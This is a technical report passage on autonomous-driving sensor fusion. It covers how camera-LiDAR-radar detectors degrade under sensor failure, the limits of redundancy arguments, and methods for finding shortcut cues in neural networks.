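TransFusion's score fell by 2.5 points when five of its six cameras failed, but it detected nothing without LiDAR. When the LiDAR's view was limited to 120°, a third of the full circle, TransFusion scored 20.3. A third of its normal score is 22.3, so this result suggests that it detected very little outside the LiDAR's view, although the cameras still covered the whole circle.

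Another test gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its laser points and left the images unchanged. TransFusion's score fell by about half, from 66.9 to 34.6, roughly in line with the share of objects that lost their points. Yu and colleagues concluded that the detectors made poor use of their cameras.

Part of this dependence comes from the design. TransFusion uses LiDAR data to choose where an object might be and then looks up the matching image features, so without LiDAR it has no candidates to check. More training on the same design could not fix that. For this reason, Liang and colleagues built their camera branch to work without LiDAR. After training on simulated LiDAR faults, their detector scored 15.7 to 28.9 points higher than earlier fused detectors under such faults.

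Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, tested 24 detectors on 27 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Fused detectors resisted corruption better than single-sensor ones overall, but those that were more robust to bad images tended to be less robust to bad laser data. Newer designs have improved the averages, though an average over many moderate faults can hide a collapse in accuracy under one severe fault. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports a mean of 63.07 mAP across the corruptions in the nuScenes version of this benchmark, 6.68 points below its score on clean data.

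*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the share of its clean-data score that a detector keeps when its sensor data is corrupted. TransFusion kept 98.5% when camera frames went missing at random and 63.3% when the LiDAR had fewer laser beams. These figures give only a rough measure of the sensors' relative importance, because the faults differed in severity. The camera test removed 20% to 60% of frames, while the LiDAR test removed half to seven-eighths of the beams.

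Comparing detectors under the same fault avoids this problem. With fewer LiDAR beams, CMT, whose developers had trained it with sensors missing at random, kept 78.6%, the most of the five detectors tested. In simulated fog, DeepInteraction, which mixes image and LiDAR features early, kept only 58.3%, while the other four kept between 75% and 81%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the early mixing, which lets noise from either sensor affect all later processing. The comparison suggests this cause but doesn't establish it, because the five detectors differ in many other ways.

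### The collapse of BEVFusion without LiDAR

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) retrained both versions of BEVFusion and a related detector, GraphBEV, and tested them on nuScenes with failing sensors. All three scored 0.0 mAP without LiDAR. A camera branch that can work alone is therefore not enough for detection if the rest of the network was never trained without LiDAR.

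They then added a repair called Grace-BEV. It gives the detector two ways of placing image features on the grid, one guided by LiDAR and one that uses only the images. A small network computes a number α between 0 and 1 from the LiDAR features and mixes the two results:

image features = α × LiDAR-guided features + (1 − α) × image-only features

A further layer then scales the mixed image features and the LiDAR features up or down before the detection head receives them.

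Training has three phases. The image-only pathway first learns to detect objects without any LiDAR. The mixing and scaling layers then train while the sensor networks stay fixed, with the LiDAR missing from a quarter of the examples and the cameras from another quarter. In the last phase, the whole detector trains together in small steps. The table gives mAP for the version of BEVFusion by Liu and colleagues:

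| Input | Ordinary training | Sensors randomly removed in training | With Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 |
| 4 of 32 LiDAR beams | 41.2 | 18.1 | 46.9 |
| LiDAR covers 120° | 20.2 | 11.8 | 41.1 |
| Half of objects lose their laser points | 34.3 | 22.5 | 59.9 |
| No LiDAR | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 |

Randomly removing sensors during training, without the other changes, improved results only when the LiDAR was completely absent and worsened them in every other condition. Grace-BEV improved every score while adding only 1.2 million weights to the detector's 40.8 million. Without LiDAR, however, CMT (37.8) and a related design called MEFormer (41.0) scored higher in the same comparison, though both are about twice as large.

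### Three explanations of a drop

A detector's score can fall after a sensor fails for three reasons, which may act together:

- **Lost information:** the failed sensor measured something that the others did not.
- **No learned fallback:** the other sensor's data contains useful information, but the network never learned to detect objects from it alone.
- **Contamination:** bad features from the failed sensor spoil good features from the other one.

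A detector trained only on the surviving sensor shows how much of the drop was avoidable. Yu and colleagues propose the standard that, when one sensor fails, a fused detector should do no worse than a detector built for the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a camera-only detector that scored 32.6 on the same data, so when BEVFusion fell from 66.9 to 0.0, lost information could explain at most 34.3 points of the drop. The other 32.6 points must have another cause, since a detector can score that much from images alone.

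The limit of 34.3 points is probably too generous, because better camera detectors exist. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, used one that scored 55.0. They ran it and a LiDAR-only detector over the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found:

| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
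|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |

At least one of the two detectors found 68.8% of the objects. The camera detector found 46.4% of the objects, about two-thirds of what the two found together, and the LiDAR detector found 60.2%, or seven-eighths. Even in a network that uses both sensors well, losing the LiDAR should therefore lower the score more than losing the cameras, but not to zero. These shares depend on which two detectors are compared.

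*MambaFusion* (2026), a fused detector whose training also included missing sensors, comes close to these proportions. It kept 67.3% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras. The match is partly luck, since mAP also depends on false alarms and box placement, but it shows that a fused network can keep much of its accuracy with only the weaker sensor.

#### Testing for a learned fallback

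Zhang and colleagues kept the design of Grace-BEV fixed and changed only its training examples, to test whether a network can lack a fallback because of its training. When the later training phases included no examples with missing LiDAR, the detector scored 67.8 on clean data but 5.2 without LiDAR. When a quarter of the training data had missing LiDAR, it scored 68.3 on clean data and 32.8 without LiDAR. The image-only pathway had learned to detect objects in both cases, so the difference was whether the rest of the network had learned to use it.

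The repaired detector's score of 32.8 is also about the same as the camera-only detector's 32.6, so it meets the standard that Yu and colleagues set. Its score without LiDAR fell back to 0.0 when it could use only image features placed with LiDAR guidance, but was 31.6 when it could use only the image-only pathway.

Training all of Grace-BEV together from the start produced a detector that scored only 4.8 without LiDAR. This is weak evidence that joint training prevents a fallback, because the detector also scored just 41.6 on clean data, so it had trained badly in general.

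Zhang and colleagues describe α as a mixing weight tuned for detection, not as an estimate of the LiDAR's reliability. Its average fell from 0.81 on clean data to 0.49 with no LiDAR at all, when a reliability estimate should be close to zero.

#### Testing for contamination

Contamination is the likely cause when a fused detector does worse than its better sensor would alone. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026), a summary of research on robot perception, describes this as a recurring failure in 3D panoptic segmentation, the task of labelling every point in a scene with its class and the object it belongs to. Corrupted sensors can lower the quality score of leading models by 5 to 16 points. Mohan does not specify whether that drop is measured against the score on clean data or the score of one good sensor, so the figure does not show how much harm fusion did.

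The weather tests by Zhang and colleagues include a clearer baseline, the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint. In simulated snow at the fourth of five levels, CenterPoint scored 11.9, while the seven fused detectors without Grace-BEV scored between 6.4 and 7.6. On clean data, CenterPoint had scored about 10 points lower than BEVFusion. Adding snowy images to snowy laser data seems to have made detection worse. However, CenterPoint processes laser points differently from some of the fused detectors, and its LiDAR network may tolerate snow better. Comparing each fused detector with its own LiDAR branch, trained alone, would show whether adding the images made detection worse.

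An approximate comparison of that kind is possible for blank images. The LiDAR branch that Liang and colleagues trained alone scored 64.9. Zhang and colleagues' version of the same fused detector scored 57.3 when they blanked all six cameras and left the LiDAR data intact. That is 7.6 points lower than LiDAR alone, but the two scores come from separate training runs.

Darkness harmed BEVFusion less than blank images did. BEVFusion scored 62.1 at the most severe level of simulated night and 56.2 with blank images. The camera-only DETR3D scored 2.0 on the same dark images, so it could use almost nothing in them. If BEVFusion could use nearly as little, most of the 6-point difference came from the unfamiliarity of blank images rather than from lost information. But BEVFusion may have extracted more from the dark images than DETR3D did.

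In a failure test, replacing a sensor's data with zeros removes its information and also gives the network an input it was never trained on. The resulting drop in performance can therefore overstate how much the network normally relies on that sensor.

### Cameras and radar

When a camera is fused with radar instead of LiDAR, the camera usually dominates, so LiDAR's dominance does not come from a general reliance on geometry. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests two object detectors and three distance-estimation models on nuScenes. Severe blur in the front camera lowered the mAP of both detectors by about a quarter, even though the other five cameras still worked. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by less than 3%. The clean scores differ between the camera and radar experiments, so only the percentage changes are comparable.

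The distance models were more sensitive to degradation in either sensor. In the worst case, blur multiplied the average error by about five, while the radar faults raised errors by at most about a fifth.

The design of the detectors explains much of this. They typically propose objects from the camera image and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, the reverse of TransFusion's procedure. False radar points therefore have little influence, but so do real radar echoes from objects the camera missed.

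These results do not show whether the networks left useful radar data unused. The radar in nuScenes produces few points, so even a detector that made the best possible use of them might lose little accuracy without them. Testing a radar-only detector, or retraining the same fused detector with camera images sometimes missing, would help show whether the radar provides too little information or the network had not learned to fall back on it.

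### Dependence on a sensor and dependence on a spurious cue

Sensor-failure tests show that a network depends on a modality, but they do not by themselves prove that it uses a spurious cue. For example, LiDAR measures distance directly, so a detector that relies on it to locate a car is using a core cue.

Suppose one detector recognises pedestrians from the shape of a human body in the laser points, and another from the bus-shelter cue described earlier. They could score equally well while the LiDAR worked, and both would stop detecting pedestrians if it failed. Only the second has learned a shortcut, and it would miss a pedestrian crossing an open road even with every sensor working.

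Passing a sensor-failure test does not rule out a shortcut either. A detector that has learned the bus-shelter cue from both sensors can lose either one and still make the same mistake.

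## Why normal testing misses shortcuts in fused systems

Developers normally test a fused detector by scoring its final output on held-out recordings that resemble the training data. A good score can hide a shortcut because networks that work differently can reach the same score, one sensor can make up for another's errors, the network has no separate output for each sensor, and several sensors can produce errors on the same object. Open-loop tests of planners can also miss shortcuts, since scores may barely change when the images are blank.

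### Different networks with the same score

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera reading and a LiDAR reading:

distance = a × camera reading + (1 − a) × LiDAR reading

If both sensors are healthy and read 40 metres, the result is 40 metres for every value of a. The test score therefore contains no information about a, although a determines what happens when one sensor is wrong:

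| Weight on the camera (a) | Both sensors correct | Camera reads 60 m | LiDAR reads 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 m | 42 m | 58 m |
| 0.5 | 40 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 0.9 | 40 m | 58 m | 42 m |

Real sensors are noisy, so the score does depend slightly on a. If each reading has an independent random error of about 10 centimetres, the combined error is about 7 centimetres when a is 0.5 and 9 centimetres when a is 0.1 or 0.9. A test that accepts any estimate within half a metre would hardly distinguish these weights. A stricter test would score equal weights higher, but only because they reduce everyday noise, and that noise doesn't show which sensor is more likely to be wrong by 20 metres.

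D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use a spurious cue. In one such failure, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored lower.

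Copying the last driving action is a structural failure when it predicts the recorded actions better than a rule based on the road does. When two sensors agree, by contrast, a network with safer weights would score just as well on the test, so developers can't use the score to identify it.

To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger set of images, with different seeds and starting weights for the fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between copies:

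| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted images. On average, two copies gave different answers for 24.5% of ordinary images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images from the same classes.

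Changing the sensor had a similar effect on ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the extra variation.

The seed can also affect how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether the models rated a sentence about a doctor, for instance, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across the models, the correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the ordinary test, the models' correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

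None of these experiments used a fused detector. The closest evidence comes from the Grace-BEV experiment, where two detectors of the same design scored almost the same on clean data but very differently without LiDAR. A test on clean data would have missed that gap, although this is not strictly underspecification because the detectors' training data differed.

Retraining with new seeds can also miss a problem. If training consistently favours one sensor, all the copies share the same weakness and hardly vary, much as the two-cue linear model always reached the same weights when trained from zero. Variation between copies is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation is weak evidence that the network is sound.

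### Sensors that cover for each other

Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, says that LiDAR and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. This redundancy is a good reason to have several sensors, but it also means that a working sensor can hide a shortcut in another sensor's branch.

Suppose a shortcut makes the camera branch miss 10% of pedestrians, and the LiDAR branch misses 2% in clear weather and 40% in fog. The network finds every pedestrian that either branch finds. If the two branches' misses are independent, the network misses 0.2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 4% in fog. If 1% of the test pedestrians are in fog, the overall miss rate is about 0.24%.

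A separate score for fog would show the drop, but the drop would look like a LiDAR problem because only the LiDAR's performance changed. Yet if the camera branch missed only 1% of pedestrians, the network would miss 0.4% in fog, a tenth as many as it does now.

Cao and colleagues ran separate camera and LiDAR detectors on nuScenes, and the results give a rough idea of how often one sensor could detect what another misses. The LiDAR detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed within 10 metres, 54% of those at 10 to 30 metres, 43% at 30 to 50 metres and 24% beyond that. Camera errors could therefore affect a fused system's score least at close range. They would lower the score more at long range, but developers expect low scores there anyway.

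One branch can compensate for a fault in another only if it works well itself, and joint training does not always produce such a branch. In the experiment with coloured and grey digits, the grey branch was too weak to correct the colour shortcut. Compensation is therefore more likely to hide a fault in the less influential sensor. TransFusion, for example, lost little accuracy when most of its cameras failed, so a fault in its camera features would probably have had little effect on its score in normal testing.

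### One answer for all the sensors

Engineers can compare the object lists from two separately trained detectors and investigate the differences, even on recordings without labels. A jointly trained network usually produces one list, and how much it relies on each sensor depends on many learned parameters that engineers cannot easily check.

A jointly trained system can still produce intermediate outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, and training corrections pass through the whole system. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which other software uses to check the model's driving. Because these outputs come after the fusion step, an engineer cannot tell from them whether all three sensors or only one supported the detection of a pedestrian.

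Cao and colleagues propose a partial remedy called a Modality Reliability Map. For each cell of the bird's-eye-view grid, it estimates what share of objects a camera detector would find and what share a LiDAR detector would find. Because the estimates use only the cell's distance, direction and number of laser points, engineers can inspect the map before a car uses it. In the underlying data, for example, the LiDAR detector's lead was larger behind the car (20 percentage points) than in front (7), possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens.

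Cao and colleagues then added the map to four trained fusion detectors. In each cell, every sensor gets a score:

score = feature score + λ × log(estimated reliability)

The feature score comes from the sensor's current data, and λ is a learned number that sets the influence of the map. A standard formula turns the two scores into weights that add to 1. If the feature scores are equal, λ is 1, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the camera and 0.6 for LiDAR, the weights are also 0.4 and 0.6.

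The map raised mAP by 1.3 points in TransFusion, 1.1 in BEVFusion and 0.4 in FUTR3D. GAFusion's gain of 0.1 could have been chance. In BEVFusion, the same extra training without the map added only 0.3 points, and a map of random values lowered the score by 0.2, so most of the gain came from the map's content.

The map makes one influence on the weights visible, but the feature scores and the rest of the network are as hard to inspect as before. It also records how often a detector succeeded, but not why. A camera detector that finds pedestrians by looking for bus shelters would be rated highly reliable wherever shelters are common. The map also leaves out weather and lighting, and it covers only missed objects, not false alarms.

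Comparing the two separate detectors' lists would flag the 31.0% of objects that only one of them found, but not the 31.2% that both missed.

### Errors that coincide

If the two detectors' errors were independent, the share of objects that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates. The camera detector missed 53.6% and the LiDAR detector 39.8%, so both should have missed 21.3%. The same calculation works at each distance:

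| Distance | Camera missed | LiDAR missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

In every distance range, the detectors missed the same objects more often than chance would predict. The difficulty of detecting distant objects therefore doesn't fully explain the overall excess of shared misses.

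Shared shortcuts are only one possible cause. A parked van can hide a pedestrian from both sensors, and a small object gives the camera few pixels and the LiDAR few points. The study also counted an object as found only if the detector's box overlapped the labelled box enough, so a detector may have picked up some of the "missed" objects but put them in the wrong place. Repeating the calculation on fully visible objects of the same class and size would remove some of these causes. Any remaining excess would be better evidence of a shared learned error.

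The miss rates also depend on the detectors. Stronger detectors missed fewer objects, both individually and together. Many of the missed objects may have been harmless, like a car parked far from the route. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that engineers should judge a sensing failure within the design of the whole vehicle, using a safety model to decide whether it matters.

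When people label the test recordings, objects that both sensors miss lower the score, but they look like ordinary hard cases. If software labels the recordings from the same sensor data, an object that both sensors miss may also be missing from the labels, in which case the score would not fall.

### The argument for redundant channels

Some engineers argue that separate sensing systems solve much of the testing problem. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car whose hardware, software or sensing failures cause at most one accident per billion hours. Confirming that rate directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, about as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year.

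They propose three subsystems based on different technologies. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of them judge it safe, so it overlooks a danger only when two subsystems miss it together. Likewise, it reacts to a false danger only when two report it. Let p be the highest hourly rate of either kind of error in any one subsystem. Let c be a number such that, for any two subsystems,

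chance that both fail ≤ c × chance that one fails × chance that the other fails

If failures are independent, c is 1. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so the chance of a dangerous error is at most

6 × c × p²

If c is 1, each subsystem can make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours and the whole system can still meet the target of one in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that developers could test each subsystem separately on the order of 100,000 examples, instead of testing the whole system on a billion.

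The conclusion depends heavily on c. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, they fail together about once in a million hours, and c is about 100. Testing each channel separately would give the same failure rate in both cases.

Measuring c directly would take a huge amount of driving. In the design with three subsystems, if errors were independent, a given pair that just met the target would fail together once in 6 billion hours. To show that c is no higher than 10, developers would have to rule out joint failures more frequent than once in 600 million hours. That would take close to the amount of testing that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Developers could deliberately create suspected shared causes, which takes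 far less driving, but this covers only the causes somebody has thought of.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption with the physics of the sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects affect radar but not cameras. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but they expect the camera to miss real objects and the LiDAR to report false ones when its pulses reflect off particles in the air.

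This argument is reasonable for sensor failures, but it does not cover what networks learn from sensor data. Two networks trained separately on the same streets, one on camera images and one on LiDAR points, could both learn the bus-shelter cue and miss the same pedestrian.

The detectors that Cao and colleagues compared also missed the same objects 1.46 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. That figure is a poor estimate of c for a safety argument because the detectors' miss rates were so high that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.87, even if the camera detector had missed every object that the LiDAR detector missed. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, the ratio could be as high as 10,000.

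Mobileye, the driving-technology company that Shashua runs, has put a version of the idea into practice. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and LiDAR. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings, and the company ran a separate fleet of development cars for each. In Mobileye's view, the sensors in ordinary fusion complement each other but are not redundant, because the car needs all of them to build its one model. Shashua compares the two channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But the channels could still fail together if they share a dependency, just as both phones can lose service if they use the same mobile network.

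Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that a system with two separate channels needs tens of thousands of hours of testing, compared with hundreds of millions for one that fuses its sensors first. The estimate again depends on the channels making nearly independent errors. With two channels instead of three, the system also can't take a majority vote. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both channels miss, but it also brakes for false alarms from either channel.

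Mobileye cites another advantage that depends less on independence. If one channel breaks down, the car can continue on the other, whereas Shashua expects a car with early fusion to have to stop at once. *MambaFusion* kept two-thirds of its detection score without LiDAR, which suggests that suitable training can narrow this difference, although that may not be enough to drive safely.

### The positions of Waymo and Tesla

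Waymo combines its sensors in one model, and a separate AI system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks paths that risk a collision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls having several kinds of sensor "indispensable". It rejects the older approach of many small modules as impossible to maintain at scale. It also rejects pure end-to-end driving, in which one network turns raw images into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily tell how such a network reached a decision.

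Such a check could catch a planner that ignores an obstacle on the object list. It would be less useful if a shortcut in the fused encoder had left the obstacle off the list. Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but in its 2025 description, the model that plans the path also produces signals for the check. Neither account specifies whether the layer has its own perception of the road, which would determine how much it protects against a shared error.

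Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard, and that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with fewer. Waymo has direct experience, but it also has a commercial interest, since higher standards favour the company with the most driving data. Axios notes that Waymo's experience does not settle the debate.

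Tesla uses cameras and an end-to-end network. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in January 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", according to New India Abroad. He thinks the cameras already capture enough information and the difficulty is extracting it.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in a 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025) that LiDAR and radar make a car less safe. He asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" This is a fair question about a fused network, because the answer depends on learned weights that an ordinary test may not reveal. Removing the other sensors leaves the car relying on the camera even when the camera is wrong, and engineers lose the disagreement that could have alerted them to the error. Musk also said that sensor conflict was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, though Futurism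 pointed out that they were already doing so in tests.

Tesla's case against modular systems is stronger. In a post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy concedes that they "may be easier to develop and debug in the beginning", but objects that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. A module that passes on only a list of objects discards everything else, including weak evidence.

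Suppose 5% of the places a car checks contain a pedestrian. At one place, the camera and LiDAR detectors each estimate a 25% chance of a pedestrian, but neither reports one because their thresholds are 30%. If their evidence is independent, the combined chance is 68%, and a system that received both estimates could brake. If both detectors are responding to the same bus shelter, the chance is still 25%. In any design, combining the evidence correctly therefore requires knowing how much the sensors' errors overlap.

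Modular systems have hidden flaws too. Each separately trained detector can learn a shortcut, and developers can build errors into the rules that connect the modules, as Uber's did in the car that crashed in Tempe.

In the tests by Cao and colleagues, combining the scores of separate detectors gave 66.7 mAP, only slightly more than the 65.5 of the LiDAR detector alone. The four fusion detectors scored between 67.3 and 72.1 before the researchers added the reliability map. Keeping the detectors separate was therefore less accurate than fusion in familiar conditions, but we can't tell from these scores whether it would have limited the damage from a shortcut.

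## Tests that show which cue a model uses

A network can get a good test score by using a shortcut, so engineers need other tests to find out which cues it uses. Some only break down the score or examine the network's internal activations. The most direct test changes the suspected cue, keeps everything else fixed and records how the output changes.

### Scores by subgroup

Worst-group accuracy, reported earlier for Waterbirds, comes from scoring each combination of class and spurious attribute separately. *NeuronTune* (2025) defines it as

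worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (accuracy on test examples in g)

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%. When every training bird had its usual background, worst-group accuracy fell to 46.4%, no better than guessing between two classes.

The measure needs labels for the cue as well as the class, so somebody must already suspect the cue. Ten yes-or-no properties of a street scene would give 1,024 combinations for each class, and most would have few examples or none. Even *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which is about finding groups automatically, measures success on subgroups defined in advance.

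Small groups also make worst-group accuracy unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts when data is scarce and the spurious correlation is very strong. The validation sets contained too few minority examples to choose reliably between models. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups and the validation set has ten images per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 67%. The model will therefore seem to have a weak group when it has none.

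### Explanation maps

An explanation map, or saliency map, marks how much each part of an image contributed to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates one by working backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it:

relevance passed to unit i = relevance of unit j × (contribution of i to j / total contribution to j)

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 4. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the network's output.

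In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to find a shortcut that nobody had noticed in a popular set of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner. LRP maps for an older type of image classifier that was not a neural network highlighted that tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". For a neural network tested on the same pictures, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its decision.

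Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut may appear in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can examine each group. For the older classifier, it separated pictures recognised by horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, and by source tags in upright or wide pictures. For the neural network, the developers had padded the edges of aeroplane pictures to make them square, which usually produced plain blue borders. SpRAy showed that the network used these borders to recognise aeroplanes, a shortcut that people inspecting the maps by hand had missed.

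Someone still has to interpret the groups that SpRAy produces. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with very small minority groups, which are often the ones that would reveal a shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested other explanation methods more systematically in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check that a network had learned the cue, they inserted the cue into images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it then moved more than 85% of those images to the cue's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% whichever cue they inserted.

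The maps often marked a visible tag whether or not the network relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs, one common method scored 0.71 on the network that used the tag and 0.76 on the network that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a model. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, people gave a model that relied on one a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations lowered people's confidence in the model but did not lead them to reject it. After a warning, the median fell to 2 for people who saw scores for named concepts but stayed at 3 for those who saw maps or influential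 training examples.

These findings limit what the maps can prove, but they do not contradict the discovery of the horse tag. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or SpRAy, and the tag was easy to see in the pictures Lapuschkin and colleagues examined. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also reaches a more positive conclusion, that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. In both sets of experiments, however, the clearest evidence that a model used a cue came from adding or removing it. Maps are useful for finding suspected cues to test this way.

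### Probes and named concepts

A probe, such as the linear decoder used on Alpamayo-1.5, is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activations. A network may not act on a fact that a probe can read, as that model's failures to brake showed.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction in a model's activations that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. Researchers then calculate how much a small step in that direction changes the model's output. This comes closer to testing whether the model uses the concept, but the direction can also represent other concepts that usually appear with the intended one. If most pedestrians in the test images stand at bus shelters, a "pedestrian" direction may partly represent shelters.

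*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing the variation in a layer's activations among all the supplied concepts and the correct label at once. When concepts overlap, ICON credits the strongest first and the others only for what remains. Suppose shelters alone explain 30% of the variation, pedestrians alone explain 25%, and both together explain 35%. In the simplest case, ICON would assign 30% to shelters and 5% to pedestrians. It also reports the 65% that neither explains.

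Rane and colleagues tested ICON on networks that classify skin lesions. They added the outline of a microscope lens to some melanoma images. As they increased the outline's frequency in the training data, ICON's estimate of its importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then audited a network trained only on images without the outline, using test images in which the outline accompanied melanoma. An ordinary probe assigned up to 12% of the importance to the outline, while ICON assigned less than 1% in the last two layers.

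In another test, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON indicated that the network was mainly using the person's sex. Retraining on data in which sex did not predict drinking reduced accuracy to 53.3%, close to chance. This supports ICON's result, but the retraining used only part of the data, which could also have lowered accuracy.

ICON measures only linear relationships and cannot identify a concept that nobody supplied. Its rule for overlapping concepts reduces false alarms, but it may also underestimate the network's reliance on a shortcut that nearly always accompanies a stronger cue. Rane and colleagues recommend checking its findings with further tests because the method observes the network without changing anything.

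Sparse autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody has named. They learn to rebuild a network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes an object detector feature that responded to hands. It was active when the detector reported knives and phones, even in images where these objects were absent or unclear.

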